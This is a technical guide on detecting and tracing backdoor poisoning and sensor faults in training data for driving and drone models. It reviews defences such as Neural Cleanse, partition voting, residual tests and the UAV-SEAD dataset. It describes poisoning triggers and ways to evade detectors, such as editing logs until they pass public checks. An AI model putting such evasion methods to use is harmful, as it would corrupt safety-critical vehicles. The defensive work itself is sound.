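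The comparison relies on many classes. The German sign dataset has 43, but a detector that distinguishes only cars, pedestrians and cyclists gives only three sizes to compare, too few to show what is normal. The tool also assumes a small, fixed trigger, so it may miss one that is large or that changes shape and position, such as mud spread over the road.

Small patterns can also fool a model that nobody poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patches that worked like planted triggers in models trained on clean data by standard methods. A low value for *s* therefore shows that a small patch can fool the model, but not that anybody poisoned it.

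Another way to inspect a model is pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may use them. It needs a set of trusted images, and it can damage the model if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition.

### Training many models on separate parts

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much harm a given number of poisoned examples can do, without trying to find them. The developer assigns each training example to one of, say, 250 parts using a simple calculation on its content, such as adding up its pixel values. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the 250 models vote on every new image.

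Adding or removing one example changes only one part of the training data, because it doesn't affect which parts the other examples are assigned to. It therefore changes one model and at most one vote. Suppose 160 models vote "cyclist", 60 vote "pedestrian" and the other 30 choose other classes. In the worst case, each change to the data turns a vote for "cyclist" into one for "pedestrian" and shortens the lead of 100 votes by two. "Cyclist" still leads by 111 to 109 after 49 changes, and the vote is tied after 50.

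For *n*₁ votes for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The value of *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. (Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number.) The guarantee in this example therefore covers 49 or 50 added or removed examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the old version disappears from one part and the new version may enter another, so the guarantee covers only 24 or 25 altered examples.

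The developer can calculate this without a clean dataset. If the models trained on the current data vote 160 to 60, any clean version of that data that differs by at most *r* examples would have led to the same answer.

Splitting the training data among models that vote lowers accuracy. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 250 parts leaves about 200 images for each model. A single model was right 35 percent of the time, and the vote raised this to 56 percent. Tran and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the whole dataset, and it scored about 92 percent. A lead of 160 votes to 60 is also wider than usual. With 250 models, only about half the test images were both correctly classified and safe against five changes to the training data.

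| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2 percent | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 percent | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2 percent | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9 percent | 4 |

More models can in principle give a larger guarantee, because each poisoned example then affects a smaller share of the votes. In these tests, however, the models became so inaccurate that they disagreed, which shrank the winning prediction's lead. Even 20 changes is a small number, since the Mirage attack on LiDAR detectors altered 16 frames, which would count as 32 changes.

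Results were much better when Levine and Feizi assumed that the attacker could change only labels. Every model could then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part of the training data. With 400 models, the traffic-sign classifier reached 95.8 percent accuracy, and half the test images would still be classified correctly after 176 labels were changed. This method would suit a developer who records the images in house but hires outside annotators. It would not cover missing bounding boxes, because it requires exactly one label per image.

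*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the original scheme's guarantee by using smaller parts and giving each one to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both the original scheme and this one are within a constant factor of the best possible, if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

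The guarantee stops a backdoor only if the trigger would fail against a model trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If a dense lump of points hides a cyclist from any LiDAR detector, the vote will miss the cyclist too. If frames are assigned to the parts separately, an object beside the road for five seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, appears in 50 frames and could affect up to 50 models. A developer could instead assign whole drives to the parts, so that one drive affects one model. The guarantee would then cover a number of poisoned drives rather than frames, but each model would be trained on data from fewer places. The car would also have to run all the models for every image, which may be too slow.

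### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

All these methods assume that poison differs from clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the two cannot be told apart without further assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. Cats with hats could also have been in the dataset by chance, and a tool that flags the planted ones would have to flag those too.

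An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Because ImageNet, a large public image collection, already includes pictures labelled "tennis ball", an attacker can add a small tennis ball to another picture and get a model trained on ImageNet to give it that label. Likewise, earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to report a deer.

Statisticians can detect outliers in some kinds of data because they know roughly how clean values are distributed, for example in a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for street photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim mainly with examples, but the central point is hard to dispute. If an attack and an accident can produce identical files, a tool that examines only those files cannot tell which one occurred.

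Each defence therefore has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, and each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | Method that relies on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different features | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Poison designed to have features like those of clean examples |
| The trigger has a simple form, such as a small patch | Neural Cleanse | A hat, or mud in changing positions |
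| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning, a method from 2021 | Some clean-label attacks |
| Every feature the model needs occurs in many examples | Deep Partition Aggregation | Rare objects, such as a wheelchair on the road |

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade activation clustering, though they called for more work on the question. By 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues could cite attacks designed to defeat defences of this type.

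Their own reply was to choose an assumption that is tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when exactly *k* training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is then

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the gain from one more example. Without poison, the model should not respond to the trigger as the attacker wants, so *g*(0) is small. With all the poison, it should, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature is even stronger, an attacker could use that one as a trigger, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the planted feature first.

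To measure these effects, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models, each on a random selection, usually half, of the CIFAR-10 images. From the results they estimated how much each training image influenced the model's answer on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly reinforce each other, so they used a search program to find groups of images that did. They then deleted the tenth of the dataset that appeared in such groups most often, or a fifth in one experiment with a large amount of poison.

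They compared their method with older ones in eight experiments. For five of these, the table shows the percentage of triggered images that the retrained model classified correctly. Before any data were removed, accuracy on images without a trigger was about 87 percent.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
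|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5 percent | 20 | 20 | 31 | 86 | 85 |
| Changed labels, 5 percent | 13 | 13 | 14 | 86 | 83 |
| Clean labels, 1.5 percent | 76 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Clean labels, 5 percent | 42 | 51 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Clean labels, simpler version, 10 percent | 52 | 57 | 72 | 71 | 85 |

Activation clustering barely worked against changed labels, although it had been nearly perfect in the original tests. The results don't contradict each other, because the datasets, models and attacks were different, but they show that a good score on traffic signs guarantees little elsewhere. Spectral signatures did better here against clean-label attacks than against changed labels, the opposite of what one might expect. A possible reason is the amount of poison. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, and if they all receive the same label, they make up about a third of that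 class, which is too many to stand out as outliers.

The new method was the only one that worked in all eight experiments, but it was clearly better than inverse self-paced learning in only one of them, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one experiment, the trigger's measured strength was close to zero because half the dataset already contained enough poison for the full effect. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on 30 percent of the data instead, but they noticed the problem by comparing their results with the list of poisoned images, so a real developer might not know how to make the same adjustment. Most developers could not train 100,000 driving models in any case.

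Under this assumption, a detection does not prove that someone poisoned the data. The method finds a feature with an unusually strong influence on the model, which may be a planted sticker or a helmet that happens to appear on nearly every cyclist. The developer should correct the data in both cases. For the helmet, this could mean adding images of cyclists without one.

### Tests on driving data

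Developers can learn little from the driving papers of 2025 and 2026 about how these tools would perform. Liao and colleagues, who planted backdoors in lane detectors with generated images of mud and cones, wrote that no backdoor detectors existed specifically for lane detection, so they tried three programs that look for signs of image manipulation. On the city dataset CULane, the best of these detected 2.7 percent of their poisoned images and 59 percent of the images from an older attack that scattered mud-like pixels over the road.

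All three programs correctly recognised more than 90 percent of clean images, which still allows a false alarm rate of several percent. They may therefore have flagged clean images about as often as poisoned ones. They are also unsuited to detecting an attack in which someone puts a real cone on a road, because the camera's image of it contains no manipulation.

Liao and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can answer questions about pictures, to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6 percent of the images with cones and 3 percent of those with mud. A newer model might flag more, but a cone beside a lane is a normal sight, so "nothing unusual" is a reasonable answer. The cone is a trigger because it is connected with wrong lane labels across thousands of images, and nobody can see that connection in a single image.

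Pruning suppressed the backdoor only when it also made the detector far less accurate. After Liao and colleagues deleted 50 of the 512 neurons in the detector's last convolutional layer, the attack success rate was still about 74 percent. Deleting 400 lowered it to 16 percent, but accuracy on clean images fell from 74 to 21 percent.

Parsons and Li did not test any defences against Mirage. They argue that activation clustering and spectral signatures would struggle for three reasons. The labels are correct, so there is no mismatch to find. The trigger is a small part of a busy scene, so its effect on the features is diluted. And both methods are designed for one label and one set of features per example, while a detector outputs a varying number of boxes for each frame.

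A developer could partly solve the last problem by extracting features separately for each labelled box and comparing all the cars in the dataset as if each were its own image. The 16 altered cars in Mirage would still be a tiny share of all the cars. If an attacker had removed boxes to make cyclists disappear, those cyclists would have no boxes to extract features from, so the developer would first need the detector-based label review described earlier.

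Parsons and Li also considered searching for the trigger itself. They think an attacker could build it from reflective sheeting, which returns enough laser light to push the LiDAR's brightness reading to its maximum. Traffic signs do the same throughout KITTI, so the researchers expect too many false alarms. Their objection seems too general, because few traffic signs stand inside the box around a car. Number plates and rear reflectors would still cause false alarms, and only a test could show how many.

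For 3D data, Parsons and Li mention a few specialised defences, including CloudFort, which divides a point cloud into regions and combines several predictions. It was built to classify single objects, so using it on a whole street scene would require a different way of combining the predictions.

### Software

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on images and short film reviews, then released it in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that began at IBM. Researchers use BackdoorBench, a benchmark from 2022, to compare attacks and defences on image classifiers. The code for Neural Cleanse is also public, but it gives sensible results only with the correct image size and number of classes.

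Some detectors in a library may not suit every type of data the library can load. Before choosing a library, a developer should check whether its current version can run the detector they need on LiDAR frames or on images with many bounding boxes. If it can't, someone has to write code that first cuts out the objects and extracts their features.

Developers can test a tool by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of their dataset, confirming that the backdoor works, and checking whether the tool finds it. Repeating the test with fewer and fewer poisoned examples shows roughly how few the tool can detect. The result applies only to triggers like the one tested, but it is better evidence of how the tool performs on the developer's own data than a score on CIFAR-10.

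### What the tools do with faulty sensor data

None of the experiments above tested these tools on data from a faulty sensor, so their behaviour on such data can only be inferred from how they work. Suppose one in fifty of the cars collecting images had a scratched camera lens. If the scratch changes the features enough, the images from those cars would form a distinct group in every class, and spectral signatures would give them high scores. Activation clustering might also put them in a group of their own. The retraining check would probably clear that group, though, because a new model would usually still recognise a car photographed through a scratched lens.

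The pattern of flagged images can help distinguish poisoning from a sensor fault. A typical backdoor with changed labels affects the one class the attacker has chosen, whereas a scratched lens affects everything the camera records. If the flagged images come from a single camera and span all classes, they therefore suggest a fault. This pattern is weaker evidence against a clean-label attack, since an attacker could alter images in several classes to imitate a fault.

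A sensor fault can also create a real backdoor by accident. Some of the triggers that Tran and colleagues planted were single coloured pixels, and a camera with a stuck pixel produces much the same mark. If that camera recorded all kinds of traffic, the mark doesn't help the model predict the label. But if it spent months filming at a bus depot, the model may learn to associate the pixel with the label "bus". Neural Cleanse could then correctly reconstruct a tiny trigger for that class, even though nobody attacked the data.

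These tools would miss faults that affect the whole dataset. If every camera in the fleet points one degree too far left, no image differs from its neighbours and no group stands out. Deep Partition Aggregation would not help either, because its guarantee covers only a small number of bad examples, whatever their origin, and a single faulty camera can spoil thousands of frames in an afternoon.

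## Tools that look for faulty sensors

Unlike many backdoor detectors, which compare training examples with one another, tools for sensor faults compare each measurement with a prediction of what the sensor should have read. Engineers call the difference the residual:

*r* = *z* − *ẑ*,

where *z* is the measurement and *ẑ* is the prediction. If a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s², its speed sensor should read 10.2 m/s a tenth of a second later. A reading of 10.3 leaves a residual of 0.1, which could easily be noise. A reading of 47 leaves 36.8, which could not.

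These tools compare a sensor's reading with a prediction, which can come from a duplicate sensor, a physical model of how the machine moves, or a model trained on earlier recordings. Each tool needs a threshold above which the difference, called the residual, indicates a fault.

### How large is too large

The usual answer is a chi-square test. Suppose a drone compares its measured position with a predicted one on three axes, and the residuals have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The test divides each squared residual by its variance and adds up the results:

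*q* = *r*₁²/*σ*₁² + *r*₂²/*σ*₂² + *r*₃²/*σ*₃².

When nothing is wrong, *q* stays below 7.81 in 95 percent of tests.

| Residuals | Calculation | Result at the 95 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0.5 m | 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25 | No alarm |
| 4, 1 and 0.5 m | 16 + 1 + 0.25 = 17.25 | Alarm |

If the errors on different axes are correlated, the formula becomes *q* = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*, where the matrix *S* holds the variances and covariances of the residuals. *S* also includes the uncertainty of the prediction. After a minute without satellite reception, for example, the standard deviation might be 3 metres instead of 1, and *q* for the residuals in the second row would then be only 1.9.

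A 95 percent threshold is far too low for a machine that tests continuously. Ten tests a second is 36,000 an hour, so a 5 percent false-alarm rate produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to about 23.8 reduces this to about one an hour, but the test then misses the 4-metre error in the table.

Alternatively, the tool can keep the low threshold but raise an alarm only after four failed tests in a row. If the errors in successive tests are independent, chance causes a false alarm only once every four or five hours. The alarm comes 0.3 seconds after the first failed test, and a single spike never triggers it, so the system needs another way to keep suspicious readings out of its calculations.

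### Duplicate sensors

The simplest way to predict a sensor's reading is to use the reading of another sensor of the same kind. With three such sensors, software can use the middle value, as the A330's computers did for most quantities. This works only if no two of the sensors are likely to share an error.

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, can compare combinations of sensors by running several copies of its navigation filter (the program that estimates position, speed and orientation) side by side. With two inertial units and two magnetometers, which act as compasses, it runs four copies, each using a different pairing of inertial unit and magnetometer. If both copies that use the first inertial unit have large residuals and the other two do not, the first unit is probably faulty. With three or more inertial units, PX4 can isolate a bad gyroscope faster by selecting the median.

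The PX4 autopilot can run several copies of its state estimator, each using different sensors, and compare their results. This can catch stuck readings and sudden offsets, but it requires spare sensors and computing power. PX4 runs only one copy by default, which protects a drone against a sensor that stops sending data but much less against one that sends wrong data.

### Motion models

A Kalman filter predicts a reading from the machine's own movement. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for another open-source autopilot, explains how this works for satellite positioning. The filter uses the inertial sensors to calculate where the drone should be. When a satellite position arrives, the filter computes the residual, which the manual calls the "innovation", and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. For example, if the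 predicted position is 100 metres along a line, the measured position is 103 metres and the measurement has a weight of 0.1, the new estimate is 100.3 metres. The filter can also use the residual to correct its estimates of speed, angles and gyroscope offset.

For a car, the prediction can take traffic into account. When a car brakes hard because the one ahead has braked, its speed drops suddenly, and a simple model might wrongly flag the drop as a sensor fault. Wang and colleagues therefore used a car-following model, which predicts a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds.

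They compared the chi-square test with and without this model. They also replaced the test with a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary around normal residuals and flags anything outside it. The table shows their results when information about the car ahead is delayed by half a second. A score of 1 means the detector ranks every faulty reading above every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

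| Injected faults | Chi-square, simple model | Chi-square, car-following model | Learned boundary, car-following model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Small | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The better prediction mattered much more than the learned boundary, but only the leading car's speed came from a real recording. Wang and colleagues simulated the following car with the same car-following model that the detector used, plus a small random term. Real cars won't follow the model so closely, so the experiment probably overstates the model's advantage.

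The learned boundary addresses a weakness of the chi-square test, which assumes that healthy residuals average zero. A delay or an imperfect model can shift that average. If healthy residuals average +1 metre, a fault of −2 metres produces a residual of −1, which the test treats the same as the normal +1. A fault of +2 metres produces +3 and seems larger than it is. A boundary learned from normal data moves with the average. Subtracting the average before the chi-square test would also help, as long as the shift stays constant.

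### Testing stored logs before training

The same residual tests work on recordings. For each kind of measurement, PX4 logs the residuals and a test ratio, which compares the residual with the limit the filter allows. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter rejects a measurement when its ratio exceeds 1, and the ratios of good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight. If a sensor's ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over a month of flights, it triggers no alarm, but a developer should inspect the sensor before using its recordings.

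PX4 comes with scripts that help find faulty sensors. One analyses a single log and plots the results, another processes a whole folder, and a third calculates statistics across all the logs, which makes flights that differ sharply from the rest of the fleet stand out. But the ratios are comparable only if the filters had the same settings. The PX4 manual suggests doubling the limit for the main height sensor when vibration disturbs the estimate, which lowers the ratio without improving the sensor. A developer can avoid this by recalculating all the ratios with one set of limits.

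Stored data also allow tests that are impossible during operation. When a car leaves a tunnel and satellite reception returns, the gap between its estimated and measured positions shows how far the estimate has drifted. This information comes too late to help the car inside the tunnel, but a developer can use it to correct the recording backwards from the exit.

A recording that fails a test can still be useful. If only the satellite position was wrong, the camera images may be suitable for training an object detector, but they would not suit a model that learns to steer from the recorded path.

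### Why slow drift escapes

A Kalman filter corrects its estimate towards the sensor, so when the sensor drifts slowly, the estimate drifts with it. Suppose a filter estimates only the position of a stationary drone. It moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each satellite reading, ten times a second. The readings then start to drift by 5 centimetres a second, or 5 millimetres per reading. The residual grows until the correction matches the drift:

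0.1 × *r* = 0.005 m, so *r* = 0.05 m.

After a minute, the estimated position is wrong by about 3 metres, but the residual is still only 5 centimetres, so a test designed for errors of 1 metre will not detect the fault. PX4 checks satellite data before it starts using them, but it accepts an apparent drift of up to 10 centimetres a second when the vehicle is stationary, so this fault could pass that check too.

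A cumulative-sum test can detect such small, persistent residuals. After each reading it calculates

*C*ₖ = max(0, *C*ₖ₋₁ + *r*ₖ − *a*),

and raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *a*, often half the residual the developer wants to detect, keeps ordinary noise from building up. Random errors mostly cancel, while a persistent error adds a little each time. A second sum with the sign of *r* reversed covers drift in the other direction.

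The drawback is a delay in detection. The table gives approximate values for the filter above, assuming the residual noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the developer accepts one false alarm an hour.

| Drift | Residual | *a* | *h* | Average time to alarm | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.15 m | 24 m | 15 seconds | 4.5 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.025 m | 77 m | 4 minutes | 12 m |

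The slower drift does more damage before the alarm, because its residual is so small that the test needs thousands of readings to distinguish it from noise. Drift is even harder to detect in a filter that also estimates speed, because the filter may treat a steady drift as real movement. The residual then returns to zero, and the cumulative sum stops growing.

An independent reference avoids this problem because it does not follow the faulty sensor. A barometer's height reading drifts with the weather and the sensor's temperature, so PX4 uses satellite height to estimate the barometer's offset. This also takes time, because satellite height is noisy. PX4 gives 1.5 metres as a typical standard deviation, so software would need to average (3 × 1.5/0.5)² = 81 independent readings to recognise a barometer offset of 0.5 metres at three standard errors. At five readings a second, that takes 16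 seconds, and longer in practice because satellite errors change slowly and successive readings are not independent.

The sensor used as the reference can itself be faulty. If satellite positions fail PX4's tests for long enough and the drone has no other source of position, the autopilot by default treats the satellite positions as correct and resets its estimate to match them. According to the manual, switching on faulty satellite positioning in flight can therefore move the estimate to a false position. Another mode avoids such resets while the drone has other ways to estimate its position or speed. Neither mode can detect false satellite data when the drone starts up, because there is no earlier position to compare them with.

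*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) used a different source of independent information, the commands sent to a drone's motors. A simplified physical model predicted the drone's next state from these commands. The detector averaged the prediction errors over a short window and raised an alarm when the average reached 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level.

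In tests with a slowly increasing offset in the inertial sensors, the alarm came an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable. The median position error at that point was below 12 centimetres. Twenty normal flights produced no false alarms, but all the flights were simulated, so the physical model was not tested against real wind or worn propellers. The paper's introduction claims a larger advantage over an ordinary residual test, with alarms at about 12 seconds versus 40, but the results section gives no details of this comparison.

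### Checks for cameras and LiDAR

A Kalman filter checks a few numbers at a time. Cameras and LiDAR produce far more data, and no one can predict every pixel of a street, so health checks for these sensors use properties that should stay similar from scene to scene.

Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. Software can divide the image into small regions and measure how much each one changes as the car drives. A region that hardly changes for several minutes is probably covered, unless it shows the sky or the car's own bonnet. Drops of water let light through but blur it, so the software also measures the sharpness of edges. Mud usually affects part of an image and fog nearly all of it, but a uniform film of dirt looks much like fog, and the software may have to wait for the weather to change to tell them apart.

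The basic check for LiDAR counts the returned points, and it works better by channel and direction than in total. One dead channel out of 64 removes less than 2 percent of the points, while driving past an open field removes many more. If the same ten-degree sector returns few points on every street, something is probably blocking the sensor's window. Intensity, the strength of the returns, can reveal a thin layer of dirt before points start to disappear. It also depends on distance, material and moisture, so the check has to compare similar surfaces at similar distances, such as lane markings ten metres ahead on dry roads.

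Calibration monitoring looks for a sensor that has moved in its mount. If a LiDAR tilts up or down by one degree, a flat road 20 metres ahead appears about 35 centimetres too high or too low. A hill or a heavily loaded boot can have the same effect, so one measurement is weak evidence. If the error persists on many roads and under different loads, the sensor has probably moved. Software can also project LiDAR points onto the camera image and search for the small rotation that best aligns the outlines of objects. This rotation should average zero over a varied drive. A persistent half-degree rotation indicates that one of the sensors has moved, but not which one.

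All these checks trade missed faults against false alarms, and a missed fault can be dangerous. In March 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million Teslas equipped with FSD, the company's driver-assistance system. The agency is examining whether the software fails to recognise when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and fails to warn the driver. The case file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis followed a preliminary evaluation opened in October 2024. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information in a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so the defect was then only suspected.

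According to the trade publication Just Auto, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation check as part of that change. Removing radar took away an independent reference that works in fog and glare. Fog affects all the cameras, so comparing them with each other helps little, and the software has to judge image quality largely from the images themselves.

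### Learned detectors

A learned detector learns what normal data look like and flags departures from them, so nobody has to write down the physics. *Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones* (Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech, 2024) describes one built from correlations between sensors. The program first records which patterns occur together in related sensors during normal flights, including how steeply each sensor normally drifts or jumps. During a flight, it checks for a sensor that freezes, drifts or jumps. If a related sensor behaves as it normally would in that situation, the program accepts the reading. Otherwise it reports a fault.

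A test of one fault-detection program used about 17 hours of data from 30 real flights of one quadcopter model. The program detected 98 percent of the faults and identified the correct sensor, and it raised false alarms in 0.03 percent of time windows. If it checked consecutive ten-second windows, that would be about one false alarm in nine hours.

The recordings came from real flights, all of them normal, so Roshanski and colleagues simulated faults by adding frozen values, drifts and jumps. They based each drift on the steepest slope they had observed in that sensor and each jump on the largest the sensor could produce, so the 98 percent figure does not cover slow drift.

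*Edge-Based Real-Time Fault Detection in UAV Systems via B-Spline Telemetry Reconstruction* (Reis and Reis, 2025) combines two learned methods. The program first fits smooth curves through the readings to fill gaps and correct uneven timing. It then runs an autoencoder, a neural network trained on normal flights to compress a sequence of readings and reproduce it. The autoencoder reproduces unusual sequences less accurately than familiar ones, so its reconstruction error serves as the residual. The second method, an isolation forest, splits the data repeatedly at random and flags readings that end up alone after only a few splits. The final score weights the autoencoder at 0.65 and the forest at 0.35.

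On public PX4 flight logs, the combination detected 93.6 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 4.2 percent of the clean data. Some logs contained real motor and sensor failures, but Reis and Reis injected most of the faults, and the detection rate covers both kinds. The combination processed each five-second window in 42 milliseconds on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano and 60 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, both small computers that a drone can carry.

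False alarms, rather than speed, are therefore the obstacle to using the detector in flight. The windows overlap by half, so a new one starts every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 times an hour. At a 4.2 percent false alarm rate, that gives about 60 false alarms an hour. This may be acceptable for stored logs, where someone can inspect the few seconds each alarm marks, but a drone can't land in response to an alarm every minute. The logs also came from a single class of vehicle, so a detector trained on them might mistake another drone's ordinary vibration for a fault.

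### UAV-SEAD

Researchers inject faults because real ones are rare and dangerous to reproduce. In *UAV-SEAD*, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) instead collected anomalies that had occurred on their own. Their public dataset contains 1,396 real flights, mostly indoors, totaling 52 hours and recorded with six configurations of quadrotor running PX4. ALFA, which Kabaoglu and Sariel describe as the most widely used drone anomaly dataset, has 47 flights. RflyMAD is larger than ALFA, with 5,629 cases, of which 497 are real flights and most are simulated.

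UAV-SEAD covers errors in a drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation. These errors can appear as drift, rapid small fluctuations or sudden jumps. Experts labelled the affected periods using four classes.

| Class | Flights | Labelled time | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| External position | 197 | 77 minutes | A camera-based positioning system loses track in poor light |
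| Altitude | 78 | 26 minutes | A distance sensor misreads a reflective floor |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 minutes | Vibration disturbs the inertial sensors |
| Global position | 41 | 36 minutes | Buildings reflect satellite signals |

The experts found nothing wrong in 900 flights. Another 141 looked abnormal but did not fit any of the classes. These made up more than a quarter of the flights with a suspected problem. This difficulty does not arise with injected faults, because the person who adds a fault knows what it is.

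A residual test can miss a drift, but it can also reject correct readings. In one recording, a drone's height changed, as both its distance sensor and its thrust indicated, but the Kalman filter treated the change as an outlier and kept the old height. If a developer had deleted every reading the filter rejected, the recording would have lost the correct heights and kept the false ones.

The dataset has limits as a test for detectors. The labels mark approximate periods, not exact start and end times, so they are poorly suited to measuring how quickly a detector responds. The experts also had no exact record of the drones' true positions and relied on comparisons between sensors and on what people could observe. A drift too slow for them to notice would be labelled "normal", and a detector that found it would be penalized for a false alarm. The mechanical class also includes overloaded motors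 and weak batteries, where every sensor may be accurate.

### Usable software

For drones, the PX4 and ArduPilot filters already calculate residuals during flight, and PX4's scripts analyse the stored logs. PX4 can also replay a flight through the filter with different settings, but only if the flight ran a single copy of the filter, so developers have to plan for this before flying. Roshanski and colleagues have published their code and data, including the versions with injected faults. UAV-SEAD is on the Hugging Face Hub, and its labelling tool is also public.

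Developers of cars and other robots usually have to supply their own motion model. The general-purpose Python library scikit-learn includes isolation forests and one-class support vector machines, but developers still have to choose the inputs and thresholds. VTNSI's fault injector, described earlier, can help with this choice. A developer can add smaller and smaller offsets and drifts to good recordings to find the smallest fault that the detector detects and how long detection takes.

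### Poisoned data that obey the physics

Residual tests detect contradictions, but poisoned data does not always contain any. If an annotator removes the boxes around cyclists in yellow jackets, no sensor reading changes, so every residual stays the same. Real objects used as triggers also pass these tests, as they pass the comparison between sensors before training.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector fails if an attacker edits the recordings, changing both the car's own readings and the information about the car ahead so that they still fit the car-following model. They consider this unlikely because the attacker would need to know the exact model and how the detector sets its thresholds.

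That argument is weaker for stored training data. An attacker who spoofs a moving car has to produce every false signal at the right moment, but one with access to a log can change the speed, acceleration and position together and take weeks to do it. If the developer tests its logs with public software such as PX4's scripts, the attacker can run the same tests on the altered log and adjust it until it passes.

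## Tracing bad training data to its cause and repairing it

The checks and tools described so far produce a list of suspicious examples, which can come from sensor faults or attacks. The developer can often narrow down the cause by comparing the flagged frames with the rest of the dataset. Frames corrupted by a fault tend to come from the same machine, while poisoned frames tend to be ones that the same people had access to change.

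The developer should preserve the data first, because deleting the flagged frames would destroy evidence of where they came from. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a procedure for investigating AI incidents. They recommend hashing and signing the datasets and model weights, and keeping copies of the model versions saved during training. They also want investigators to consider from the start that there may have been no attack.

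### Six comparisons

Comparisons between cars, weeks or annotators should use the percentage of each one's frames that were flagged instead of the number flagged. A car that recorded half the dataset will supply about half the flagged frames even if nothing is wrong with it.

| Comparison | Usual sign of a sensor fault | Usual sign of poisoning | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensor | One sensor, or one model of sensor | Several vehicles, if the attacker changes labels or stored files | A bad software update affects the whole fleet. A stolen upload account may affect only one car. |
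| Date | Starts on one day or grows slowly, and ends with a repair | Follows a delivery, an upload or a labelling job | A loose connector comes and goes. An attacker may start on the day of a repair. |
| Weather and temperature | Often worse in cold, rain or vibration | No link | A scratched lens is the same in all weathers. A reflective trigger may show up only in sunlight. |
| Contributor or annotator | No link, once the vehicle is taken into account | One supplier, account or annotator | A misread instruction produces the same pattern. |
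| Class | Every class the sensor records | One class, or one pair of classes | Availability poisoning can affect all classes. A weak LiDAR loses small objects first. |
| Effect on the model | Lower accuracy in general, or on data from healthy sensors | Normal accuracy, with a specific error when a pattern is present | Label flipping lowers accuracy. A fault can create a trigger by accident. |

This table is inferred from how faults and attacks work, and nobody has checked it against many real cases. Its rows can also overlap. If one annotator labels everything from one car, the vehicle and annotator comparisons give the same result whether the car or the annotator is at fault. The developer can find out which by checking that annotator's labels for other cars and having someone else label a sample from the suspect car.

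### An invented case with 400 flagged frames

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 frames, 5,000 from each of 20 vehicles, and a check flags 400 of them. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Vehicle 7 recorded 380 of the 400 flagged frames, all after 3 March, and they include every class. That is 7.6 percent of its 5,000 frames. The other 19 vehicles recorded the remaining 20, or 0.02 percent of their 95,000 frames. This strongly suggests that something happened to vehicle 7 around 3 March, most likely a fault such as a camera slipping in its mount.

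The check may have missed some defective frames. If vehicle 7 recorded 2,000 frames after 3 March, the check passed 1,620 of them, and these could have the same defect in a less visible form. The 20 flagged frames from other vehicles need a separate explanation.

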